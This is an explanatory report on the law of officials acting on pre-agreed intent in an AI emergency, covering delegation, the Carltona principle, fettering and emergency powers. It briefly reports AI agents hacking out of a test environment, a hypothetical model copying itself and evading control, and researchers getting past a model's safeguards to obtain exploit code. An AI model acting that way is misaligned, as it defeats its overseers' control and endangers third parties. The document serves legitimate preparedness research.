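# Legitimacy and accountability when officials act on pre-agreed intent in an AI emergency

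## What it means to act on pre-agreed intent in an AI emergency

Pre-agreed intent is a purpose, with limits, that superiors set before a crisis so that subordinates can choose how to achieve it. Armies have relied on it, with varying success, since the nineteenth century. It matters to governments and AI companies because an advanced AI system could do grave harm while the people entitled to stop it are asleep or on a plane. The person on duty would then have to decide what to do using ambiguous evidence and a page describing what the minister or chief executive would want. Whether that person acts lawfully, whether the public has reason to accept the act, and whether the person could defend it to an inquiry a year later are separate questions.

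### Commander's intent

The military name for the idea is commander's intent. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines it as a short statement of an operation's purpose and of the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. It lets subordinates act without further orders when the plan no longer fits events, and it sets the limits of their initiative. Commanders write it themselves and keep it to a brief paragraph at most, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. Subordinates choose the means. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes NATO's description of this style of command as giving the "what" without necessarily prescribing the "how". When Ulysses Grant set out William Sherman's part in the Union campaign of 1864, he named the army to break up and the country to push into, but declined to draw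 up a plan and left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way". He did ask to see Sherman's plan as early as possible, and Sherman sent him one within a week.

The practice grew out of Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena in 1806, as Samuel White recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility* (2025). Prussian reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and that waiting for orders wasted that knowledge.

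Acting on pre-agreed intent depends on conditions that a signed document does not create. The U.S. Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among its principles for acting on intent, and it warns that shared understanding is perishable. Commanders deliver their intent face to face where they can, so that subordinates can ask what a phrase means. How much freedom they allow depends on factors including risk, training, and legal and ethical ambiguity. A government duty officer may never have met the minister whose intent he is supposed to carry out, and nobody has much practice at this kind of emergency. By those criteria, an AI emergency looks like a poor candidate for loose control, but tight control requires a superior who can be reached.

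### How it differs from its neighbours

A subordinate who follows an order to shut down a service has chosen little, and can later explain the shutdown by saying that a superior ordered it. Someone acting on intent has to choose the act and judge that it serves the purpose at that moment. Under the Army's doctrine, subordinates contact the commander with a recommendation if there is time. If there is no time or no contact, they must depart from their orders. If they are unsure whether to call or to act, they should act, provided that the act stays within the intent. This strong preference for action suits a battlefield, where hesitation loses ground, but it needs a fresh argument before anyone applies it to switching off software that hospitals may be using.

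Delegation is the transfer of a legal power, or of its exercise, to another person. A statement of intent may accompany a delegation but is not itself one, so a minister can explain exactly what she would want done and still leave her official with no power to do it. Military writing tends to blur this distinction because a commander already holds lawful authority over the troops and passes some of it down through orders and standing procedures. A civilian officer who wants to command a private company needs a legal power over that company, which his minister's wishes do not give him. A person who delegates a decision also remains responsible for it. The Army's rule is that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. White agrees and criticizes an Australian inquiry into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan for treating decentralized command as part of the explanation for what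 senior officers had not known.

Under a fixed trigger rule ("if X, do Y"), people decide in advance what to do. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall fast enough, and a nuclear reactor shuts down when its readings leave the safe range, without anyone on shift deciding whether to act. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes similar circuit breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. For an AI that is working against its operators, it instead recommends deliberate steps, with harsher steps requiring authorization from higher up. AI developers' "if-then commitments" are closer to fixed triggers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) describes them as specifying who acts and how once a dangerous capability reaches a threshold, without anyone having to predict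 when that will happen.

Under a trigger rule, the person on duty only has to decide whether a specified event has happened. Someone must first define that event, and nobody has done so convincingly for loss of control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should start an emergency response. Some designs combine a trigger with judgement. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* lays out a scheme in which a developer's loss of control over a model sets off escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and no single actor sees the whole risk. The trigger determines whom to tell, but deciding what to do about the model still requires judgement.

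Acting on intent can resemble disobedience, and this resemblance worries superiors most, since a subordinate may do something that no order permits, or that an order forbids. The Prussians saw this willingness to depart from orders as a virtue. In a story that White retells from the war of 1866, an officer pleads that he was only following orders, and his commander replies that the king had made him a major in the belief that he "would know when not to obey". Acting on intent serves the superior's purpose, whereas a disobedient subordinate puts his own judgement of the goal in place of his superior's. He may be right to, but he cannot then defend himself by appealing to his superior's intent. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), which the 2019 manual replaced, allowed departures from orders only when the orders were unlawful, put soldiers' lives at needless risk or no longer fitted the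 situation, and required the subordinate to tell superiors as soon as possible. The duty to report is a useful practical test, because it is hard to believe that someone was serving the minister's purpose if he then hid what he did from the minister.

### Why AI raises the problem

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system is causing or about to cause grave harm, and delay makes the harm worse. The second condition excludes harms that build slowly. A biased lending model can do serious damage over years, but two more hours of it change little, so officials have time to ask permission. The emphasis on time goes back at least to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which defined preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI.

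Much of the recent work concerns loss of control. Gruetzemacher uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Somani and colleagues define it more broadly, to include any failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI with potentially catastrophic consequences. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk (2025)* describes a concrete version, in which an AI evades its creators' control, acquires resources, copies itself and gathers power. A similar but milder incident has already happened. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that, in July 2026, OpenAI models under test hacked their way out of their test environment and attacked another AI company.

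Such an event could move faster than the people in charge can respond. *SoK (2026)*, a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, finds that AI systems can act faster than people can monitor and approve their actions, so some actions may go unobserved or become irreversible. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow window in which a capable system has just escaped its operator but still depends on computers that someone can identify and switch off. After that, it may have copies elsewhere. If he is right, the system would be easiest to contain in the early hours, when officials have the least evidence and the fewest senior people are available.

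How fast an AI emergency would unfold is open to dispute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* says loss of control would probably come gradually and then suddenly, rather than overnight. Some response plans assume a slower pace. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on a discussion forum, has experts diagnose and officials decide between hours 24 and 48. At that pace, officials have little need for pre-agreed intent because they can simply find the minister. The case for it depends on events speeding up suddenly and on how often that happens outside office hours, and no one has good data on either.

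Speed matters more because the people who detect an AI emergency seldom have the power to act on it. Companies see the evidence first, since detection rests mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring. The power to compel anyone lies elsewhere, typically with a senior official. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill of July 2026, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with two other senior officials. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the gap with an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. They argue that states need to know well before such an event who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would stop it. In a pilot, they rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list and judged that all but one would need advance preparation. Each capability received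 at most two ratings, so they treat the result as closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

Officials in an AI emergency may lack information and a plan as well as authority. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times with different groups, who played the senior officials advising the U.S. president. The players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, and learned only about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Until then, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They expected to need information from AI companies and network owners, and they thought the country had no worked-out plan. A role-play cannot show how fast a real incident would unfold, but this one suggests that a superior, once reached, may have little to add except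 permission.

Hardly anyone has written about what to do when permission never comes. Gruetzemacher touches on it in a footnote about the most extreme measure he considers, a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure. He suggests that if nobody can coordinate with the people who control that infrastructure, there may have to be protocols that default to shutdown without further directives. A lack of communication would then trigger the measure for which a false alarm would do the most harm.

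### Lawful, legitimate, defensible

An act is lawful if the law permits it. It is legitimate if the people it affects have reason to accept it as rightfully done, even when they disagree with it. It is defensible if the person who did it could explain it to a body with the power to question and judge them, and a fair-minded questioner would accept the explanation in light of what the person knew at the time. An act that meets one of these standards usually meets all three.

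A cloud provider's contracts might let it suspend any customer without giving reasons, and no other law might prevent this. If a night manager then suspends a small clinic's account on an unchecked rumour, he has acted lawfully, but the clinic has no reason to regard the decision as rightfully made, and he could not justify it to anyone who asked.

Legitimacy on its own is harder to picture, because being lawful is a large part of why people accept decisions. The 2012 Army manual states that keeping to the law while using initiative builds legitimacy. But imagine a city council that holds open hearings about an AI system running the local water pumps, then votes almost unanimously to switch it off. The pumps belong to a regional authority, so the council has no legal power over them. Its technical officer switches the system off anyway, without opening a warning an engineer had sent him.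 The residents had their say and can reasonably accept the decision as their own, but it was unlawful, and the officer cannot defend the way he carried it out. Someone who thinks legitimacy requires legality will reject this example, and that disagreement is substantive.

The last example is an engineer at a cloud provider who sees what looks like a model copying itself onto another firm's servers. She disconnects the servers using a login she has no right to use. This is illegal, and the other firm never gave her authority to decide. But she had tried every number on the call list, she chose a step she could undo in minutes, and she reported herself promptly. An inquiry might find little wrong with her judgement.

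### The test case

In an invented test case, an alert at 03:00 suggests that a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, is acting outside its operator's control. There is a 30% chance that the alert is genuine. An on-call engineer at the company that operates the model and a duty officer in government have to decide what to do. Neither can reach a superior for two hours. Each holds a signed statement of intent, the engineer's from the chief executive and the officer's from the minister. Both statements use the same words, directing them to contain such a model, to prefer reversible steps, and not to wait if delay might let the model spread.

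The engineer can stop the company's own runs, meaning the work the model is doing for the company, or cut off its customers, some of whom may depend on the service overnight. The duty officer cannot do either directly. He can ask the cloud provider whose computers the company rents to cut the company off, or he can issue what looks like a binding order to do so, whether or not any law gives him the power. On Gruetzemacher's scale, stopping the company's runs at a single site belongs to the mildest class of containment. Denying a company its computing power comes closer to the intermediate class, for which Gruetzemacher would want authorization from higher up.

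On these odds, officials who act at once will be responding to a false alarm seven times in ten. In the other three cases, waiting would leave a real emergency unaddressed for at least two hours. Suppose a step causes harm C whether or not the alert is genuine and, if it is, taking the step now averts additional harm H. Acting at once then has the better expected result when 0.3 × H is greater than C, that is, when H is more than about 3.3 times C. H covers only the harm that two hours' delay would add, since superiors can decide for themselves at 05:00. A reversible step usually has a lower C, so one of the four options can pass this test while another fails it on the same evidence. However, nobody on duty knows H, and the calculation doesn't address who is entitled to take the risk.

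The statement is less helpful than it appears. It gives no probability, so "such a model" could mean one that has escaped or one that might have. A customer's outage is reversible in the sense that service can be restored, but restoring it does not undo harm to a patient in the meantime. The minister's signature also does not show whether the minister had any power over cloud providers.

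## When an official's decision counts as the decision of the person who holds the power

A duty officer who orders a cloud provider to cut off an AI company may later have to explain to a court what authority he had to do so. He will probably cite the minister's signed statement of intent and argue that the order was really hers, because she had the power to give such an order and he served the purpose she had written down.

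That argument works only if four things are true:

- The minister has a legal power that covers the order.
- The law allows someone other than the minister to exercise that power.
- This official is one of the people whom the law allows.
- Serving the minister's purpose amounts to exercising her power.

Whether any minister has such a power over AI depends on particular statutes. If a statute gives the power to "the Secretary of State" without mentioning officials, the law of delegation determines whether an official's decision counts as the Secretary of State's. Judges developed that law in disputes over factories, prisons, taxes and visas, usually without urgent deadlines.

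### The Carltona principle

An official's decision does not generally count as the decision of the person who holds the power. When a legislature gives a power to a named person, that person must ordinarily exercise it personally, as the Australian Government Solicitor explains in *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022), a briefing for government departments.

British ministers have a large exception to this rule. It is named after Carltona Ltd, whose factory the government requisitioned during the Second World War. Wartime regulations gave the power to the Commissioners of Works, whose First Commissioner was the Minister of Works and Planning. An assistant secretary, a civil servant in the ministry, made the decision on their behalf. The company argued that a commissioner should have considered the matter personally, but lost in 1943. Lord Greene, in the Court of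 Appeal, reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one, and that public business would stop if the law required them to. He also gave a constitutional reason, which Ekins and Laws quote at length in *Mishandling the Law* (2020). The minister answers to Parliament for what officials do under his authority, so if he gives an important matter to someone too junior, any complaint should be made in Parliament.

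Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision is in law the minister's own. Lawyers distinguish this from delegation because no power passes from the minister to the official. *The Gerry Adams judgment* (Lock, 2020) cites a later case for the point that the official needs neither specific authorization beforehand nor ratification afterwards.

If the principle covers the power, the duty officer hardly needs the minister's written statement of intent, because his post already lets him act as the minister. If Parliament reserved the power to the minister personally, the statement cannot help him, because she is not free to share the power. At most, the statement is evidence that she chose him for this kind of decision and thought him senior enough to take it.

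The principle also has a limit that matters for AI, because governments may put their experts in separate bodies. In *Bourgass* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a prison governor could not exercise a power that the prison rules gave to the Secretary of State. As Ekins and Laws summarize it, the governor held his own statutory office and was not a civil servant under the minister's direction. The minister's involvement was also a safeguard against abuse by the prison, which would have been lost if the governor could act for the minister. An officer at an independent AI regulator might be in the same position as the governor.

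A 2005 case bears on the last of the four premises. Ministers had banned kava-kava, a herbal tranquillizer, without knowing that a leading expert opposed the ban, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the law treated them as knowing what their civil servants knew. According to the slides published with Fegan's *The Carltona principle and the Supreme Court judgment in R v Adams* (2020), the court held that an authorized official's act is the minister's act, but the official's knowledge is not the minister's knowledge. Lord Justice Sedley thought it bad government for someone ignorant of a matter to decide it based on what an adviser knew.

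That weakens one version of the duty officer's argument, that the minister herself took the decision when she signed months ago and he merely carried it out. When she signed, she knew nothing about this alert, this company or its customers. Somebody who knows those facts has to decide, and at 03:00 only the officer can. His argument then depends on whether the law will treat his decision as hers.

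### The detention order that nobody senior had considered

In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a junior minister's decision to detain a man did not count as the decision of the Secretary of State. In July 1973 the minister, who worked in the Northern Ireland Office, signed an interim custody order against Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. The order let the government hold him without trial on suspicion of involvement in terrorism. Adams tried to escape twice and received prison sentences of eighteen months and three years for the attempts. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 legal opinion that the government had released under its thirty-year rule. Its author had warned that a court would probably expect the Secretary of State to have considered such a case personally. Both sides accepted that the Secretary of State, William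 Whitelaw, had not considered Adams's case. The five judges unanimously held that the order was invalid and quashed the convictions.

Lord Kerr, who gave the judgment, began with the wording of the relevant law, which let the Secretary of State make an order where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism. A separate paragraph allowed junior ministers, among others, to sign "an interim custody order of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr inferred that the drafters had deliberately separated making an order from signing one, because an order made by a junior minister could hardly be an order "of the Secretary of State".

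He then considered the gravity of the power, which he called momentous because it allowed potentially indefinite detention without trial. Finally, he thought it was evidently practicable for the minister to decide personally, because Whitelaw's successor but one, Merlyn Rees, considered every order himself from March 1974. Lord Kerr also doubted, without deciding the point, that courts should presume the Carltona principle to apply whenever a statute names a minister. He preferred to examine each statute without that presumption.

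The case matters to anyone planning to act on intent because the junior minister seems to have done what his superior would have wanted. In *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), a written statement to the UK Parliament that accompanied clauses to reverse the ruling retrospectively, the government said there was no real doubt that the Secretary of State would have made the same decisions on the same material. Even if that is true, it was no defence in court. The judges looked at who had made the decision, so correctly guessing what the right person would have decided was not enough.

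Ekins, an Oxford law professor, and Laws, who once ran the office that drafts the government's bills, think the court got this badly wrong. They read the list of signatories as a familiar drafting technique for limiting how far down the department the Secretary of State's power could go, and the Attorney General had described it that way to Parliament at the time. They also argue that the Carltona principle has to be the default. Statutes seldom mention it because governments have drafted them on the assumption that it applies. If courts decide case by case whether it applies, officials cannot know in advance which decisions they may take.

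Ekins and Laws use caseload figures to dispute the court's view of practicability. Ministers made 45 interim custody orders in the first five weeks of the scheme, more than one a day. In an earlier case about life sentences, judges had let junior ministers decide partly because of the burden on the Home Secretary, although there were only 274 cases in an exceptional year and 127 in an average one. Rees may have managed only because he made fewer orders. Ekins and Laws seem to be right about practicability, but their argument does not affect Lord Kerr's reading of the wording.

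Other lawyers were less alarmed. In Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* (2020), written on the day of the judgment, Paul Daly thought the result entirely conventional, since courts had long accepted that a statute could displace the principle. Lord Kerr's doubts about a presumption were not needed for the result, so later courts need not follow them. Lock worried more about the officials. A court applies these largely subjective factors after the event, and if it concludes that the power was personal, the official's decision never had any legal effect. Officials therefore have to guess, when they make a decision, what a court will later conclude.

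The seriousness of a power to cut off an AI company's computers would probably not prevent an official from using it on the minister's behalf. In a 1976 case, *In re Golden Chemical Products*, a judge allowed an official to use the minister's power to ask a court to wind up a company, although he thought the power could be ruinous. Lord Kerr rejected that judge's view that a power's seriousness is irrelevant, but he did not say that the case should have been decided differently. An order that also took down a hospital's systems would be harder to defend.

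The practicability argument is harder to apply here. Lord Greene excused ministers from deciding personally because they had too many decisions to make, but AI emergencies should be rare enough for a minister to handle every one. She may, however, be out of reach during the two hours when a decision is needed. Neither *Carltona* nor *Adams* settled whether that is enough to let an official decide for her. Ekins and Laws point out that Parliament had the same worry about custody orders in 1972, since a Secretary of State might be in the air and out of contact.

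But their own evidence shows that Parliament has sometimes required the minister to decide the particular case even when it was urgent. Under the Interception of Communications Act 1985, which they quote as a model of clear drafting, a senior official could sign an urgent warrant to intercept communications only if the Secretary of State had expressly authorized that warrant. The warrant lapsed after two working days unless the Secretary of State renewed it.

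Lord Butler, a former Cabinet Secretary who wrote the introduction to *Mishandling the Law*, notes that in Britain any Secretary of State may exercise the powers of any other. Ekins and Laws consider it a defect of the ruling that an urgent order might have to come from a minister in the wrong department, but in an AI emergency this could help. If the responsible Secretary of State were unavailable, a duty desk that can reach all the others could ask one of them to decide, so it would need pre-agreed intent less often.

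### Delegates and stand-ins

Australian lawyers distinguish delegation from authorization, while British usage tends to conflate them. When a minister delegates a power under a statute that permits it, the delegate becomes a second decision-maker, who signs in their own name and uses their own judgement, and the act is legally their own. When a minister authorizes an official under the Carltona principle, the official signs for the minister, and the act is legally the minister's.

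A minister's statement of intent binds a delegate less than it binds a stand-in. According to the Australian Government Solicitor, a minister may not direct a delegate how to use his discretion, or attach conditions such as consulting somebody first, unless the statute allows this. She may issue guidelines, which the delegate can take into account and depart from. So if she properly delegates a shutdown power and also gives the officer a page directing him "to contain such a model", he may depart from that direction. She keeps more control over a stand-in, but then relies on a court finding an implied power to authorize one.

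The case for treating an official's decision as the power-holder's own is weaker for rare decisions than for common ones. In *O'Reilly* (1983), the High Court of Australia let tax officials issue demands for information on behalf of senior officers, partly because no commissioner could deal personally with millions of assessments. In *Dunn* (2008), a federal judge refused to let staff of the Australian Crime Commission stand in for its chief executive when disclosing information to other agencies. Nobody had shown that such disclosures were frequent enough to make it unrealistic for the chief executive to decide each one personally. An emergency shutdown would also be rare, so it looks more like *Dunn* than *O'Reilly*.

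### The American presumption and its limits

American law has a more permissive default. When Congress gives a power to a federal officer or agency, courts presume that the recipient may subdelegate it to a subordinate unless there is affirmative evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, stated this rule in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023), a Harvard professor who had clerked at the court recalls that the cases before that opinion seemed to him "a confusing mess."

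The agency in that case still lost, because it had given its power to outsiders. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to decide which parts of their networks the established telephone companies must share with rivals. The Commission passed much of that job to state regulators and argued that it could because Congress had not forbidden it. The court disagreed because the state regulators were not the Commission's subordinates. An agency that wanted an AI company's engineer or a cloud provider's night manager to exercise its shutdown power would face the same objection.

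The presumption also only permits an agency head to subdelegate. She still has to do it, and American agencies generally do it in writing. The *Code of Federal Regulations* (2011) contains the Federal Communications Commission's standing delegations, which let listed officials issue orders on matters within their responsibility. A Justice Department opinion describes how the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development delegated powers to both senior officers and their deputies, so a deputy could act even while his superior was on duty.

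The presumption does not hold when Congress has chosen the decision-makers itself, and the leading example closely resembles action on pre-agreed intent. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court considered a statute that let the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General he had specially designated, approve applications for wiretaps. While the Attorney General was away from Washington, his executive assistant approved one. The assistant had the Attorney General's permission to act in such circumstances and had concluded from earlier cases that his superior would have said yes. The Court held that Congress had confined the decision to the officers named in the statute, and the prosecutors could not use the wiretap evidence. As in *Adams*, knowing the superior's mind did not make the decision valid. A court applying the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which would name the Secretary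 of Homeland Security, would have to decide whether Congress had meant the Secretary alone.

Congress gives some emergency powers to the President personally, and section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code sets out a procedure for delegating them. The President may designate the head of a department or agency, or another official whose appointment needs the Senate's consent. He must make the designation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register. He may attach conditions and revoke the designation at any time, and he remains responsible for what the official does. A civil servant on the night shift is not one of these officials, and could receive the power only if the department head subdelegated it and neither Congress nor the President had ruled that out. The next section of the Code preserves any other right to delegate that the President already has, but an officer would be unwise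 to rely on such a right to justify a shutdown.

The Constitution limits who may receive such a power. Under its Appointments Clause, the President appoints officers of the United States with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint "inferior" officers. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer and needs such an appointment, and in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) it stressed that an officer also holds a continuing position. Most civil servants are employees without such an appointment. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that a superior must be able to review the final decisions of inferior officers who judged patent disputes.

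Ordering a company to stop using its computers seems to be an exercise of significant authority. A department that wants a duty officer to do it would be safer if its head formally appointed him and kept the power to reverse his decision in the morning. One could reasonably argue that a turn on a night rota is too occasional to be an office, but a company facing ruin would certainly contest that.

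### Fettering: when nobody weighs the facts

Even if the officer may lawfully decide, a nervous minister might want to remove his discretion by writing that he *shall* order disconnection on any alert above a certain level. This conflicts with the rule against fettering discretion. Someone to whom the law gives a choice may adopt a policy about how to use it, but must not apply the policy so rigidly that nobody considers the case at hand.

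In the leading British case, the Board of Trade could make grants towards industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. It therefore refused a grant to British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970 because an authority may follow a firm policy as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. In the same year, a planning minister lost a case because he had let a colleague make his decision, by refusing permission to dig gravel solely because the agriculture minister objected. An officer who orders disconnection whenever a company's monitoring software raises an alert is arguably letting the software's designers make the decision in the same way.

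Statements of intent generally satisfy this rule better than fixed triggers, because they set out what matters and leave the officer to assess the facts. But a drafter can easily write a trigger by accident. Under the statement in the test case, the officer should not wait "if delay might let the model spread". Delay might always let it spread, so if he reads the phrase as a command, he has no reason to weigh the 30% probability or the customers who depend on the service overnight. The statement then fetters his discretion as thoroughly as the trigger would.

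Triggers can also be lawful. If the legislature enacts one, nobody has a discretion to fetter. An agency with power to make general rules may also be able to write a trigger into them. Even an administrative trigger may be lawful if it tells the officer to order disconnection *unless* he sees a good reason not to, and he does look for one. In a fast emergency, that might mean a two-minute call to the company's engineer. It is hard to say whether a court would accept so little, but it would be better than no call.

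Leaving the judgement to an official solves the fettering problem only if the official is entitled to judge. The closest case to acting on a statement of intent is the High Court of Australia's *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023). The immigration minister could replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if he thought this was in the public interest. Only he personally could exercise this power. He instructed officials to refer requests to him only in "unique or exceptional circumstances". Officials read the requests, decided which qualified, and closed the rest.

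The court held by six to one that the instructions were invalid. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Guidelines for referring cases to the Minister under the Migration Act 1958* (2023), the court reasoned that the phrase was a rough version of the public interest test, so officials who applied it were making the judgement that Parliament had reserved to the minister. Justice Gordon thought the minister could have decided in advance not to consider cases with certain *objective* characteristics, because officials would then only have had to recognize those characteristics. Justice Steward, dissenting, thought the instructions harmless because they affected nobody's legal rights. His reasoning would not protect a shutdown order, because such an order does affect legal rights.

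The two rules favour opposite kinds of instruction. The minister should avoid mechanical instructions if officials may exercise her power, but if only she may exercise it, instructions that call for judgement are the risky ones, and she would do better to decide in advance exactly which cases she means. *Davis* does not prove that she could order a shutdown this way, since Justice Gordon was discussing a decision not to consider requests. Ordering a shutdown in advance, against a company nobody has yet identified and over an event that has not happened, would be a much bolder step. Justice Edelman noted that Parliament could solve the problem by adding a subsection that lets officials decide.

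### What the document has to contain

A minister who wants her duty officer to be able to act needs an instrument of delegation. It should begin by citing the statutory power she is delegating and the provision that lets her delegate it. If the drafter cannot find both, the minister may be unable to delegate the power.

It should then identify the recipient by post, so that it does not lapse when somebody changes jobs. The Australian test is whether a person familiar with the public service could tell who holds the position at a given time. "The duty officer" may fail that test if three agencies each have one. It should also cover a deputy, preferably allowing the deputy to act even when the superior is available, as the American housing department does. If the deputy may act only when the superior is unavailable, a company's lawyers can hold a long dispute over whether that condition was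 met.

The limits need more care than the purpose. The document should describe the events that permit an official to act and the acts it covers, such as ordering a provider to suspend one customer's computing for up to four hours. In the United States, a President acting under section 301 can attach conditions. An Australian minister usually cannot, and "only after trying to reach me" looks very like the kind of condition that the Australian Government Solicitor warns against. She can often delegate part of a power instead, such as the power as it applies to models whose developers have reported a loss of control. A condition and a partial delegation may differ by only a few words, but the difference determines whether the clause is valid.

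An order also has to convince the person who receives it. A cloud provider's night manager cannot tell a genuine order from a bluff unless it cites the power and the delegation, and he can check the delegation only if the government has published it or sent it to him beforehand. The old interception law similarly required an official who signed an urgent warrant to record on it that the Secretary of State had authorized it. New ministers should also sign again, because although Australian delegations survive a change of minister, courts there have given conflicting signals about whether a stand-in's authority does.

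The duty officer in the test case has a signed statement of intent, but no document that identifies a power or authorises him to use it. He may ask the cloud provider to cut the company off, since a request changes nobody's legal rights, but he may not present the request as an order. A binding order would be lawful only if a statute gave the minister the power to issue it and the law, regardless of the statement of intent, treated the officer's decision as the minister's. British law might do so under the Carltona principle.

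## Emergency powers over AI and who may use them

Governments hold several emergency powers that might apply to an AI system. Legislatures wrote most of them with wars, floods or foreign enemies in mind, and gave them to presidents, ministers and heads of agencies. The table lists the main ones and two that legislators proposed in 2026. Its last column gives the most natural reading of each text, though a court might read it differently.

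| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | What it permits | Speed | Review | Could a duty officer use it at night? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control notice | Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Unacceptable risk that an item reaches military intelligence in listed countries | Requiring a licence for exports | Immediate | Narrow court review | Possibly, if the bureau has authorized him |
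| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | National emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Blocking transactions with a foreign interest | Hours, once the President decides | Congress and courts | No |
| US Defense Production Act | President, who has delegated much of it to department heads | Needs of national defence | Putting defence orders first and allocating resources | Probably days | Courts | Very unlikely |
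| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident "has occurred" | Ordering an AI company to restrict or shut down a system | Immediate, once the Secretary decides | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Not on the text alone |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | King in Council, or a senior minister if that is too slow | An emergency that has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur | Almost any proportionate regulation | Hours at best | Parliament and courts | No, but he could use powers that the regulations gave him |
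| UK data-centre shutdown power (proposed amendment) | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Directing the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in it | Immediate, once regulations exist | Parliament; High Court for enforcement | Perhaps, on the minister's behalf |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Measures are "necessary and appropriate" | Requesting that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Probably weeks | EU courts | No |
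| Chinese emergency law | Governments from county level up | An emergency in their area | Local control measures; network restrictions need State Council approval | Immediate duty to respond | Mainly higher levels of government | Unclear |

### How export controls took two models offline

The US export-control power is the one that has taken a frontier model offline. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

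The government heard about this and became alarmed. An administration official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received an order to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

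Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and the official told Axios that Lutnick's department had made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

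Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

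An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The department had sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, but never one nearly this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

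Both grounds look weak. Anthropic's customers send requests to the model over the internet and do not receive a copy, and the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Mayer Brown's lawyers take as a sign that the department lacked that power. They also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act and, if not, what entitled him to skip it.

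A customer, Legion LegalTech, soon asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the general statute on judicial review of agencies. A challenger must therefore show a more basic flaw than poor reasoning, such as that the department had no power to act.

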